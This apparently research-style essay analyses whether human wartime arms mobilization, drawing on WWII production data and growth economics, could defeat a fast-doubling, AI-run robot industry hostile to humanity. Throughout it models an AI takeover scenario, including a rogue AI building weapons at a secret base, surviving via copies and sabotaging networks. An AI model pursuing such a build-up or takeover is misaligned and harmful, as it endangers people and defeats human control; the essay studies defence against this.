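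These are good reasons to doubt that every country would ban robot factories in advance. They are weaker reasons to think a country would leave the factories alone once it recognised them as a threat, because the profits would then no longer matter much and the factories might still be few enough to destroy.

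## The case that a surge can decide the matter early

Armies fight with the weapons they have at the time, and a small industry can't have made many, however fast it is growing. Suppose an automated industry starts at 0.1% of human arms output and doubles every six months. After three years it has grown 64-fold, to 6.4% of prewar human output. If the human side has meanwhile raised its output tenfold, the industry makes only 0.64% as much. It would match human output after 6.6 years, which is too late if the human side attacks in the third year and wins.

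Nobody seems to have published a defence of wartime mobilization as an answer to an AI takeover. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* makes the related argument that an AI would find it hard to cause human extinction, but an AI could win a war without killing everyone. Anyone making the case for a surge has to combine separate arguments, and the most developed of these is a theory of why wars start.

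### Fighting before the balance shifts

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model of war to a conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human ability. In the model, two sides divide a pot of resources. Either can start a war, which destroys part of the pot and gives the winner the rest. A side with a 50% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of the pot would get 40% of it on average. Since fighting wastes resources, some peaceful division is always better for both sides than war. They may fight anyway if they disagree about who would win, or if one side can't trust the other to keep a deal.

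Humans would have trouble trusting a fast-growing industry run by AI, because it could demand better terms every year. Suppose, for illustration, that the human side has a 95% chance of winning a war now and a 30% chance in five years, and that a war at either time would destroy 20% of the resources at stake. By fighting now, the human side could expect to end up with 76% of the resources. In five years, the industry could expect 56% from a war and would accept nothing less in a settlement, so the human side could keep at most 44%. Unless it places a high value on five years of peace, the human side does better to fight now.

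Political scientists call this preventive war. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and, according to some scholars, Germany's decision to fight in 1914 before Russia grew stronger. The temptation to attack grows with the size and speed of the expected shift, and with the declining side's chance of winning today. An industry that is tiny now and doubles every six months would make that temptation very strong.

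Goldstein expects the shift to come from AI systems becoming more capable, not from their factories multiplying. Goldstein also wants to prevent such a war rather than win it, and the proposals for doing so include capping improvements in AI and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. Goldstein notes that the rising side can see a preventive attack coming and strike first.

### What each side has in the first years

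At first the human side owns nearly all the mines, power stations and factories. It also has arsenals that took decades to build, which the crossover calculation leaves out. The industry may not have its own workforce. In the first stage that Forethought describes, AI systems still direct human workers, who could stop the growth by refusing to work.

A surge also adds the most output relative to the robot industry early on, when the industry is smallest. In the first year of a tenfold, three-year surge, human factories raise their annual output by 115% of its pre-war level. A robot industry that starts at 0.1% of that level and doubles every six months adds 0.3%. Over all three years, the robot industry makes the equivalent of 17 days of pre-war human output, counting both weapons and factories, while human factories make 11.7 years' worth.

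Countries have carried out wartime surges, but nobody has built a self-replicating industry. The first one would probably suffer start-up delays, and every quoted doubling time is a calculation rather than a measurement. This is a good reason to be more confident about M than about D.

History gives less reason to expect that a surge would deliver weapons quickly. Harrison (*What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, 2026) finds that the United States has repeatedly drafted soldiers much faster than it could equip them. It declared war on Germany in April 1917, but its troops did not enter major combat in large numbers until the summer of 1918. Before the Second World War, it had a head start from producing arms for its allies, a lot of idle industry, and fairly secure supply chains. Harrison doubts that a country could easily recreate those conditions. A slow start would matter a great deal to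 a plan that depends on winning in the second or third year.

### How much the surge itself adds

A ten-to-one lead in output is a convenient test, though no margin guarantees victory. The table shows how many months the human side keeps at least that lead, with no surge and with a tenfold surge over three years.

| Starting ratio (s) | Doubling time (D) | No surge | Tenfold surge |
|---|---|---|---|
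| 1% | 3 months | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| 1% | 6 months | 19.9 | 39.9 |
| 1% | 12 months | 39.9 | 79.7 |
| 0.1% | 3 months | 19.9 | 27.6 |
| 0.1% | 6 months | 39.9 | 59.8 |
| 0.1% | 12 months | 79.7 | 119.6 |

With a six-month doubling time and a 1% start, the surge doubles the time available, from 20 months to 40. If the industry starts at 0.1%, however, the human side has a ten-to-one lead for more than three years without any surge. The early-window argument therefore supports acting early more than it supports mobilizing, because the human side could probably attack in the first two years with the forces it already had.

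A surge helps most if people need longer to prepare, or if the industry is so well defended that a ten-to-one lead isn't enough. It also has to start early enough. Once an industry that doubles every six months reaches 10% of human output, a tenfold surge over three years can't preserve the ten-to-one lead, because human output would grow more slowly than the industry.

### Economists who doubt that output will explode

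The human side would have far more time if the industry doubled slowly, and many economists doubt that AI will make output grow explosively. They usually define explosive growth as at least 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years, and the crossover in the standard example would take 26 years instead of five.

One of the lowest estimates comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 put AI's contribution to total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) at about 0.07 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs: AI can affect tasks that make up 20% of GDP, firms can profitably automate 23% of those tasks, and doing so saves 27% of the cost. Multiplying these three figures by an adjusted labour share of 53.5% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion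 and Simon Bunel put higher inputs into the same formula and get a gain ten times as large.

Acemoglu's figures describe an economy in which AI takes over tasks worth less than 5% of GDP. The data so far look more like that than like explosive growth. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI has had a small effect on American productivity growth and that most firms use it little or not at all. But forecast growth depends heavily on how much work AI automates. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year by 2030.

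Binder replies that the slow forecasts implicitly predict that full automation won't happen. If machines could do all the work, Binder argues, neither scarce resources nor construction lags could hold growth down to a few percent a year. The forecasters may still be right that growth will be slow, but the reason would be technological rather than economic. This seems a fair answer to Acemoglu, whose estimate doesn't apply to an industry without human workers.

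It is a weaker answer to the economists surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). They forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even supposing that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Experts in the survey also disagreed more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it would arrive. Binder could respond that the scenario specified what AI can do but not how widely people use it, and that respondents were told to allow for regulation and other delays. But then the forecasts depend on adoption, which is partly an economic and political matter. A hostile industry might adopt automation much faster than ordinary firms, since it wouldn't need anyone's permission to replace its workers.

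The economist Samuel Hammond grants even more in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). Hammond allows for AI workers that match humans in every respect and still struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. The essay partly responds to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

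Hammond objects first to the way growth models treat capital. In the simplest of them, once AI replaces labour, doubling the number of machines doubles output. If output rises even slightly less than in proportion to capital, growth eventually slows. This matters less for a crossover, which takes about ten doublings, than for growth that is supposed to go on forever. If the industry in the standard example starts out doubling every six months, but its output rises with capital to the power of 0.9 instead of 1, the crossover comes after 7.5 years instead of 5.0.

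If the power were much lower, at 0.68, the crossover would take 38 years with technology standing still. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that AI research could improve technology fast enough to make up for a power that low. Hammond expects the returns to research to keep shrinking, and cites a finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years. Binder's estimate of roughly annual doubling doesn't depend on who is right about research, because it assumes no new technology beyond automation. It does assume that output keeps pace with capital, which seems plausible while ore and building sites are plentiful, since a second factory with its own robots should make about as much as the first.

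Hammond's other main objection is that somebody has to want the output. People get tired of pizza, however cheap it is. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, they would soon be producing far more than anyone would buy, and profits would collapse. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) include buyers among the five conditions they think double-digit growth requires. They expect an explosion in what AI can do, but consider growth of 4–5% a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Weak demand could hold back an industry that sells robots to people, but not one that keeps its robots to prepare for war.

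A forecast for a whole economy is also a poor guide to a small part of it. An industry that makes up 0.1% of GDP and doubles every year adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth in its first year and 3.2 points in its sixth. After ten years it would be as large as the rest of the economy, so if Moll and Imas are right, no such industry will start soon and grow undisturbed for a decade. But their forecast of 4–5% growth is easily compatible with the industry's first five years, when people would have to notice it.

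### Noticing the industry, agreeing to act, and reaching it

People can use the early window only if they recognise the industry as hostile while it is still small. They might see the factories without knowing what the AI systems running them intend. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure and that nobody has fought a war of this kind before. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always obey, which would make them slow to see a threat.

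A few air strikes might be enough to wreck a robot industry while it is small, but it would hardly stand out among the world's ordinary factories and data centres. Humanity uses nearly 20 trillion watts of power, counting all fuels, which is about twice Shulman's round figure. If arms production took 4% of that, an industry with 0.1% of human arms output would need about 800 megawatts, less than one large nuclear reactor produces.

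Early action also needs political support when the evidence of danger is weakest. A government would have to ask its citizens to accept shortages, and perhaps casualties, because of factories that made a thousandth as many weapons as its own. Harrison counts political will as one of four foundations of mobilization, alongside the economy, the workforce and industry, and warns that a shortage of any one can hold back the rest. Harrison considers the political environment in the United States fractured. An air raid like Israel's in 1981 needs much less public support than years of mobilization, so a government that recognised the threat early might well choose the raid.

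People may know where the factories are and still be unable to attack them. The factories might be in a country with nuclear weapons whose government profits from them, or among plants that the human side needs for its own surge. The AI systems could also survive the loss of their factories if copies were running elsewhere. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* raises the possibility that a rogue AI builds more and more advanced technology at a secret base. The outcome in that scenario is less clear if people have other AI systems to help them, which suggests that shutting down every AI at the first sign of trouble could be a mistake.

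The industry's side could also act before it was attacked. Harrison describes mobilization as a contest in which each side tries to expand its own production and disrupt the other's, and an AI with few factories might still be very good at sabotaging computer networks. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI could beat the combined forces of humanity. If it could do that with methods that need little industry, such as the biological weapons in *AI 2027*, a hundredfold human lead in arms output might not help.

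## How large wartime surges have been, and why they levelled off

In the standard example, mobilization raises human arms output tenfold in three years, and the earlier tables also include a threefold rise. The Second World War is the best test of these figures. In 1946 Raymond Goldsmith, who had headed the economics and planning division of the American War Production Board, published estimates of arms production in six countries. He valued all weapons at 1944 American prices, so a given tank counted the same whichever country built it. The economic historian Mark Harrison (1988) reproduced the estimates in *Resource mobilization for World War II*. The table gives them in billions of dollars a year, with the growth over two three-year periods. The total includes Canada.

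| Country | 1935–39 average | 1940 | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 | Growth 1940–43 | Growth 1941–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 38 | 42 | 25× | 9.3× |
| Britain | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 11 | 11 | 3.1× | 1.7× |
| Soviet Union | 1.6 | 5 | 8.5 | 14 | 16 | 2.8× | 1.9× |
| Germany | 2.4 | 6 | 6 | 13.5 | 17 | 2.3× | 2.8× |
| Japan | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5× | 3.0× |
| All six | 5.2 | 17 | 28 | 82.5 | 93.5 | 4.9× | 3.3× |

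Between 1940 and 1943, only Britain and Japan increased wartime production three- to tenfold. The increase was slightly below threefold in the Soviet Union and Germany, and far above tenfold in the United States. Measured from 1941 instead, the American increase drops to 9.3-fold and the British one to less than twofold. If the whole human side mobilized against an automated industry, the combined figures would be the best guide, and they suggest that a tenfold increase in three years is optimistic.

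The countries' surges differ so much mainly because they started from different levels, and the United States made few weapons before the war. Mark Harrison (2019), in *World War II*, lists military spending as a share of GDP. Between 1939 and its highest recorded level, the share rose from 1% to about 45% in the United States, from 15% to about 55% in Britain, from 22% to about 76% in Japan and from 23% to about 70% in Germany. The American share rose more than fortyfold, while the others rose three- to fourfold.

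An earlier starting point makes every multiple larger. Peak arms output was about 7 times the 1935–39 average in Germany, 10 times in the Soviet Union, 15 times in Japan, 22 times in Britain and 140 times in the United States. But those increases took six or seven years and included rearmament before the fighting began.

The size of the surge affects the timing of the crossover less than one might expect. In the standard example, the crossover comes at 60 months with a tenfold surge. It would come at 47 months with Germany's multiple for 1940–43 and at 68 with America's.

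The German figures are the most disputed. An official index of German arms output more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, and many observers credited this "miracle" to the armaments minister, Albert Speer. Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, explain why the index exaggerates growth. Speer's staff used the first two months of 1942, when output was low, as the base. They also counted repaired aircraft as well as new ones and included weapons from occupied countries. In occupied Poland, output for the German forces nearly quadrupled in just over two years.

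Comparing whole years removes some of the exaggeration. Both the index and Goldsmith's estimates roughly double between 1942 and 1944. Scherner and Streb (2016) revised the German figures and found no sudden change when Speer took office in 1942. Output had been growing all along except for a dip in 1941, so Speer's choice of base period made a recovery look like a surge.

### Why the measure changes the answer

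American aircraft production grew much more by some measures than by others. According to *The Production Record*, a history of the American aircraft programme, factories made more than 96,000 military planes in 1944, nearly 16 times as many as in 1940. Output rose more by weight, 45-fold, because the average plane had become almost three times as heavy. Engine horsepower rose 27-fold and the value of the planes 30-fold.

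These increases took four years. At the same average pace, three years would give an eightfold rise by number, which is within the three- to tenfold range, and a 17-fold rise by weight, which is well above it.

Weight probably better measures how much work the factories were doing, but the number of planes matters more if an army needs them in many places at once. M and s must use the same measure, because an automated industry that builds small drones will have a much larger starting ratio by number than by weight. Switching only M from number to weight would add one and a half doublings to the calculation, or nine months if the industry doubles every six months.

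Besides hiring workers and converting factories, aircraft makers also raised output per worker. The workforce grew perhaps 16-fold while output by weight grew 45-fold, so each worker was producing nearly three times as much. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labour to build a B-17 bomber in January 1943 and only 18,600 a year later. Factories had switched from building each plane in one place to using assembly lines, where workers could learn a single task quickly.

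Estimates of growth differ even for one country in one year. By Goldsmith's figures, American munitions output grew 90% from 1942 to 1943. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) compares three other measures of American war output, which grew by 56% to 78%. The estimates differ partly because no ordinary market set the price of a bomber. The government often paid manufacturers whatever their costs were, plus a profit.

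Output of a single weapon can grow much more than arms output as a whole, because factories can switch to it from other weapons. *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (Mark Harrison, 2000) lists output by type of weapon. Between 1940 and 1943, Germany increased its output of artillery and other guns about 12-fold but its output of rifles only 1.7-fold. The Soviet Union made 38,000 mortars in 1940, 230,000 in 1942, and only 7,000 in 1944, when it had other priorities. If only one or two kinds of weapon worked well against robots, people could probably raise production of those far more than tenfold.

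### How fast surges doubled

Denain and Rivière measured how fast production grew before and during several surges. The table's last column gives the growth during each surge as a doubling time.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during | Doubling time during |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
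| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |

Binder and Forethought both expect an early automated industry to double in about a year. American factories run by people doubled their output of fighters, tanks and synthetic rubber faster than that. Their munitions output as a whole doubled every 7.7 months between 1940 and 1943, on Goldsmith's figures.

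Then growth slowed sharply. American munitions output rose 4.4-fold from 1941 to 1942, 1.9-fold the next year and 1.1-fold the year after. At that last rate, another doubling would have taken about seven years. American output doubled 4.8 times between 1940 and its peak, while the automated industry in the standard example has to double ten times to catch up.

Mark Harrison's study of industrial mobilization describes this slowdown with logistic curves, which start out like exponential growth and flatten as they approach a ceiling. The percentage growth rate is proportional to the room that remains below the ceiling, so production at half the ceiling grows at half its original rate, and production at 90% grows at a tenth. Harrison fitted these curves to war production up to its peak for the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Britain in the Second World War, and for Britain in the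 First. The fitted growth rates imply that production in the Second World War at first doubled every 4.6 months in the United States, every 6.3 in the Soviet Union and every 8.3 in Britain. In the First World War, British production at first doubled every 5.3 months.

In every case but Germany's, the estimated ceiling was only 3–8% above the highest output the country reached. A logistic curve always has a ceiling, but the fit could have put it much higher, as it did for Germany, where the best fit had a ceiling 569 times the actual peak. Harrison considers that implausible and concludes that German production rose too gradually for the curve to describe it.

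The curve fitted to American output reaches half its ceiling around September 1942, nine months after the country entered the war. Output was still growing very fast then because it had started from so little, and anyone who extended the trend would have predicted far more weapons than the country ever made.

### Why output stopped rising

The United States had a large reserve of workers and used it up. Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model*, reports that 11.3% of the civilian labour force was unemployed in 1939 and another 5.9% had government emergency jobs. By 1944 unemployment was 1.2% and the emergency programmes had closed. Total hours worked peaked in the summer of 1943, a few months before munitions output levelled off.

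By then, new arms workers often had to come from industries that the war also needed. Moore (1944), in *Industrial Materials Output and Total Industrial Production in Peace and War*, found that employment in 11 of 14 basic industries, including coal, metal mining and lumber, had fallen considerably from the levels of 1941 or 1942.

Skilled people were harder to replace. At the end of 1938, the five leading American airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each, and five years later they employed over 100,000. Assembly lines helped them use unskilled workers, but they still needed experienced managers and engineers. *The Production Record* cites a study that found the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on how fast the industry could expand. Rockoff writes that later in the war the air forces had more planes than pilots.

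Materials limited production less uniformly. At its peak, American steel production was 1.8 times its 1939 level, while aluminium production was 6.9 times as high and magnesium 72 times. The aluminium and magnesium industries started small, so the rest of the economy could supply the labour and equipment to expand them many times over, but steel was already one of the country's largest industries. Moore's index of basic materials output was 35% above its 1939 level by 1941 and rose no further in 1942.

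New plants could relieve a shortage, but they took time. A presidential committee settled the design of the synthetic rubber programme in September 1942. An important plant was running by May 1943, and by 1944 synthetic rubber had made up for the natural rubber that Japan's conquests had cut off. Ford tried to build B-24 bombers on an automobile-style assembly line at Willow Run, near Detroit. It started production later than most other aircraft manufacturers.

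Building factories and machine tools also takes steel and skilled labour that could otherwise go into weapons. Machine tools are an especially awkward bottleneck because making them requires other machine tools. In March 1942, American army officers warned that plants could stand idle for lack of equipment or materials, and that the country could end up with tanks without guns. Germany had made a similar mistake in the First World War. Its interior minister complained in 1917 that finished and half-finished factories had neither coal nor workers, and that the country would have had more munitions if it had used its existing factories instead of building new ones.

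Civilian needs also limited wartime surges. Mark Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, calculates that the Soviet Union moved 44% of its national output from civilian to military uses in two years, more than any other major power did in the same time. Soviet factories kept making weapons, but by the end of 1941 the rest of the economy was in chaos. Shortages of coal, electricity, transport and food threatened the war effort, and the government had to start treating their supply as seriously as that of weapons. Some workers who had left the farms had to go back.

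Germany and Japan eventually devoted about three-quarters of their output to the war, and both economies then collapsed. No major power stayed at that level for long. But bombing, blockade and invasion also contributed to the collapses, so these cases don't show that three-quarters is too much for a country that isn't under attack.

The United States never came close to such hardship. Household consumption kept rising, and the government never had to order people into factory jobs. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that American production levelled off partly because the armed forces wanted less. By July 1943 munitions output had reached 86% of its wartime maximum, and officials could already see that it would soon be more than enough for victory. Copper, aluminium and steel production peaked between June 1943 and March 1944, then fell because orders fell. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S.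 Industry in World War II*, also thinks output could have been higher.

This is a good reason not to treat the American peak as a physical limit. A country fighting for human survival might push further. But the extra output would not keep it ahead of a robot industry for long. If the United States had devoted 70% of its GDP to the war, as Germany did in 1943, instead of 45%, and its arms output had risen in proportion, it would have made 1.6 times as many weapons. A robot industry that doubles every six months would make up that difference in less than four months.

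### Most of the surge was conversion

Total industrial output grew far less than arms output. American arms output in 1943 was more than a hundred times its pre-war average. Time magazine reported that American industrial production in January 1943 was 89% above its level before war broke out in 1939. Production experts hoped for perhaps another 10% by midsummer, which the magazine thought was about the limit.

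American munitions production rose mainly because the United States devoted a larger share of its industry to arms. Munitions production grew 25-fold between 1940 and 1943, according to Goldsmith's figures, but Moore's tables show that total industrial output in July 1943 was only 1.67 times its 1940 level. The larger share devoted to arms accounts for the remaining factor of 15. In doublings, growth in total output contributed 0.7 and the larger share 3.9. By 1944, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, more than half of the workers in manufacturing, mining and construction were on military contracts.

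Even the 89% may be too high. The official index estimated the output of many finished products from hours worked, adjusted for changes in productivity, and Moore considered these estimates less reliable than the other figures. Without them, the index rose only 36% from 1939 to July 1943. The true increase is probably between 36% and 89%, because a ton of steel takes much more work to make into a bomber than into a girder.

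Estimates of growth in the whole economy vary too. Gropman writes that gross national product grew 52% between 1939 and 1944, while Harrison finds that GDP nearly doubled from 1938, a recession year. Gropman also writes that industrial output tripled, which conflicts with the official index. For the crossover calculation, the difference between 50% and 100% growth is only 0.4 of a doubling.

### Measuring both sides in the same unit

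Because conversion accounts for a large share of the surge, the crossover calculation is easy to get wrong. The surge multiple M is for arms output, but estimates of an automated industry's size are often given as a share of all industry or of GDP. Combining the two without converting one of them gives the wrong answer.

Measuring both sides' output as a fraction of prewar human industrial output avoids the trap. Human arms output at the peak of mobilization is, on this measure, the share of industry that makes arms multiplied by the factor by which total industrial output has grown. If 40% of industry makes arms and total output has doubled, arms output is 40% × 2, or 0.8 times prewar industrial output.

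If the automated industry starts at 1% of all human industry, it has to grow 80-fold to match that, or double 6.3 times. This takes 38 months if each doubling takes six months, and 76 months if each takes a year. The standard example takes longer, 60 and 120 months, because its automated industry starts at 1% of arms output, which is much smaller than 1% of all industry.

The usual formula gives the same answer if both inputs refer to arms. Suppose 4% of industry makes arms in peacetime. An automated industry with 1% of all industrial capacity could make a quarter as many weapons as the human side makes in peacetime, so s is 25%. Human arms output rises from 4% of pre-war industry to 80%, so M is 20. Dividing 20 by 0.25 gives 80 again. Combining M = 20 with s = 1% would wrongly give 2,000, or 11 doublings. If the industry doubled every year, that mistake would put the crossover 4.6 years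 too late.

The table shows how many doublings the automated industry needs for different starting sizes and human peaks. In the first column of results, 40% of industry makes arms but total output doesn't grow. In the last column, total output doubles and none of it goes to civilians.

| Automated industry's initial share of all industry | Human peak 0.4 | Human peak 0.8 | Human peak 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
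| 1% | 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 0.1% | 8.6 | 9.6 | 11.0 |
| 0.01% | 12.0 | 13.0 | 14.3 |

If the wartime peak in the common unit were not 0.8 but an impossible 2, the automated industry would need only 1.3 more doublings. M can look almost unlimited because a country that made almost no weapons before the war can multiply its arms output a hundredfold.

The 40% in the example is close to the highest share of GDP that the United States has spent on its military. That spending includes soldiers' pay, which doesn't go toward making weapons, but the share of industrial workers on military contracts was higher than 40%. If 55% of industry made arms, the peak would be 1.1 instead of 0.8, and the automated industry would need about half a doubling more.

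The calculation also assumes that people and machines are as productive in arms factories as they were in civilian ones, which may not be true at first. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that American war industries in early 1943 were about 75% as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939. At that efficiency, the human peak in the example would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, and the crossover would come 0.4 of a doubling earlier.

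National figures can also overstate what humanity as a whole could do, because some countries used the output of others. In 1943 Britain used resources equal to 57% of its national income for the war, but its own contribution was only 47% of national income. Much of the rest came from the United States. Humanity would have nobody to import from, so a sum of national war efforts has to leave out such transfers.

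### Would a surge today be larger or faster?

Since Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and Europe have rapidly increased artillery shell production without fully mobilizing their economies. They did not close car plants or ration food. Output had been flat, then grew 1.7-fold a year. Three years at that rate would give 4.9-fold growth, the same as the six powers' combined growth from 1940 to 1943.

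Shell-making was a small industry, though, and small industries are the easiest to multiply. Shells are also much simpler than guided missiles, which need rocket motors, sensors and electronics, often from a few specialized suppliers. The growth in shell output is therefore weak evidence about how quickly countries could increase production of missiles, or of anything else that might stop an army of robots.

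Most countries now spend only a few per cent of GDP on defence, so full mobilization could produce a very large M, as it did in the United States. But in the common unit, the human peak might well be lower than America's in the Second World War. In 1939, about one American worker in six was unemployed or in an emergency job. A country with few spare workers can't expect mobilization to double its total output. The Soviet Union was already short of labour in the late 1930s and had to take resources for rearmament mainly from household consumption. If total output didn't grow and 40% of industry made arms, the human peak would be 0.4.

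Higher incomes, however, might make a surge easier to sustain. Mark Harrison finds that in both world wars poor countries' economies tended to break down under massive attack, partly because their farms were unproductive and stopped feeding the cities. Just before the Second World War, nearly three-fifths of Soviet workers were in agriculture, compared with about a quarter in Germany. Today's industrial countries need far fewer people to grow their food, so they could probably spare a larger share of their workers for longer. But even if the share of industry making arms doubled from 40% to 80%, the crossover would be delayed by only one doubling of the robot industry.

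The speed of a surge would depend heavily on where it took place. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a new robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, while similar projects elsewhere typically take two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant can take 6 to 10 months. In a three-year surge, Western countries would therefore have to rely mostly on conversion, because a new factory started on the first day might produce for only the last year. China could build several rounds of new factories in that time and use the output of the first to equip the next.

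Human mobilization would be much weaker if China did not take part, or if the automated industry were in China and had taken over its factories. Losing half of the world's convertible industry would halve peak human production. Losing the half that can build factories fastest would also slow the rise in production, which matters if the human side hopes to win in the first two or three years.

AI might ease the shortage of managers and engineers that held back aircraft production in the 1940s. It could plan factory conversions, redesign parts for unfamiliar machines and coach new workers. In a conflict with other AI systems, people could use AI this way only if they had systems they trusted. Even then, better planning would mostly help them reach the ceiling on output sooner, since they would still have a limited number of factory workers.

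## How quickly an automated industry could double

The crossover depends more on the doubling time than on any other input, and past growth is a poor guide to the doubling time. Forethought notes that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and that some goods in high demand, such as solar panels and electric cars, have doubled about every two years. But people did the work in those industries, using materials and machines from a much larger economy. The published estimates therefore start from the cost and output of robots and factories, and all assume that AI can operate machines at least as well as people do.

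### How soon a robot pays for itself

The quickest estimate compares the cost of a robot with the value of its work. Forethought starts with an American manual worker who earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could triple that worker's output by working day and night, and AI could double it again by making the robot twice as productive as the average worker, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder values a robot's work at about $260,000 a year but expects mass production to cut its cost to $30,000, so it would pay for itself in six weeks.

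An industry can't double as fast as an estimate based on robot prices would imply, because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If the owner expects to use the factory for ten years, the price of each year's robots has to cover a tenth of the factory's cost. An industry that doubles in a year has to build a whole second factory in that year, so its factory cost for the year is ten times as high.

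The size of this correction depends on how much of the robot's price pays for the factory, which Forethought doesn't estimate. Call that share f, and let the doubling time be D years. Over one doubling, the robot's work has to cover its other costs plus the larger charge for the factory. In thousands of dollars:

240·D = 100·(1 − f) + 100·f·(10/D)

The doubling time is 13 months if the factory accounts for a fifth of the price, 19 months if it accounts for half, and just over two years if it accounts for the whole price. Forethought's own corrected figure is one to two years, partly because building factories in weeks instead of years would be very expensive.

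Forethought then shortens this to about a year or less, arguing that perhaps half the cost of a robot pays for human thinking, which AI would do almost for free. But halving all the costs shortens the doubling time by less than half, because a faster-growing industry has to pay for its factories sooner. In the formula above, it reduces the range to 9 to 17 months. "About a year" still seems reasonable, but "or less" is only right if the factory makes up a small part of the robot's price.

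Shulman made the same tenfold correction in the conversation with Patel, but he expects it to be offset by mass production, better technology and no longer having to pay for human skill. Together these might cut the cost of a $50,000 robot to $5,000. The robot industry would then double in less than a year, and later in months.

Shulman uses energy as another check in the 80,000 Hours interview. The best solar panels produce as much energy as it took to make them in less than a year, and thin-film panels in a sunny desert can do so in about eight months. Rapid expansion lengthens this time because building new panel factories also takes energy, but Shulman thinks further improvements could let energy production double every month. Both of Shulman's estimates assume a lot of technological progress, so they are weak evidence of how fast an industry could double with existing machines.

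### How much factories make in a year

Forethought puts more weight on comparing the value factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The essay gives these figures in billions, which must be a slip, and its summary table inverts the ratio.) If all of that value could go into new factories, manufacturing would double in about 25 months.

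This estimate rises because complex factories often take more than a year to build and human labour makes up roughly half the cost of new plant. However, Forethought thinks that running factories day and night would outweigh the labour cost, and that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Its adjusted estimate is 6 to 12 months. The essay's last line on the subject gives "a few years", but its table and Forethought's forum summary both give about one year.

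The data support a doubling time of two years, and the rest of the estimate depends on a judgement about AI managers. The data don't account for the steel, electricity and roads that a new factory needs, and the mines and power stations that supply these inputs may cost much more relative to their output than a factory does. Some of the $2.6 trillion was also food and medicine, which can't be used to build factories. A better estimate would have to trace every input to its source.

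### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

Input-output tables show how much each industry buys from every other, which makes it possible to calculate how fast an economy could grow. To see how, suppose an economy consists of steelworks and machine shops, which use the same kind of machine. Building a machine takes 10 tonnes of steel. Each year, a machine in a shop builds one new machine, a machine in a steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel, and a tenth of all machines wear out.

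If the economy has 150 machines, it should put 100 in the shops and 50 in the steelworks. The steelworks then make 1,000 tonnes a year, which is exactly what the shops need to build 100 machines. Fifteen of these replace worn-out machines and the other 85 are additions, so the economy grows 57% a year.

Any other split gives slower growth. With 75 machines in each place, the steelworks make 1,500 tonnes but the shops can use only 750, and the economy gains a net 60 machines. With 120 in the shops and 30 in the steelworks, there is steel for only 60 new machines, and the net gain is 45. The best split gives the von Neumann growth rate, 57%, which the economy can sustain as long as it also divides its new machines two to one.

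New machines start work as soon as they are finished, so growth compounds within the year. The doubling time is therefore 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. At 57% a year, it is just under 15 months.

With hundreds of industries, the same reasoning becomes an equation between lists of outputs:

x = Ax + Wx + gBx

Here x is the output of every industry. Per unit of output, A is how much of each good industries use up, W is how much they need to replace worn-out equipment, and B is the equipment and buildings they need in place. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest g for which some mix of outputs satisfies the equation. In the example, making one machine a year takes 1.5 machines, so 1 = 0.1 × 1.5 + g × 1.5, which again gives 57%.

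The 57% growth rate is for machines that run themselves. Suppose instead that every ten machines need one robot to operate them, and that a robot takes the same resources to build as a machine and wears out as fast. The economy then needs 165 machines and robots to make 100 a year, and its growth rate drops to 51%.

### What the American data give

Binder did this calculation for 398 American industries, using 2017 tables of what each industry buys, what equipment and buildings it owns, and how quickly those wear out. Binder added $7.1 trillion of public roads, water systems and power plants that private industry depends on.

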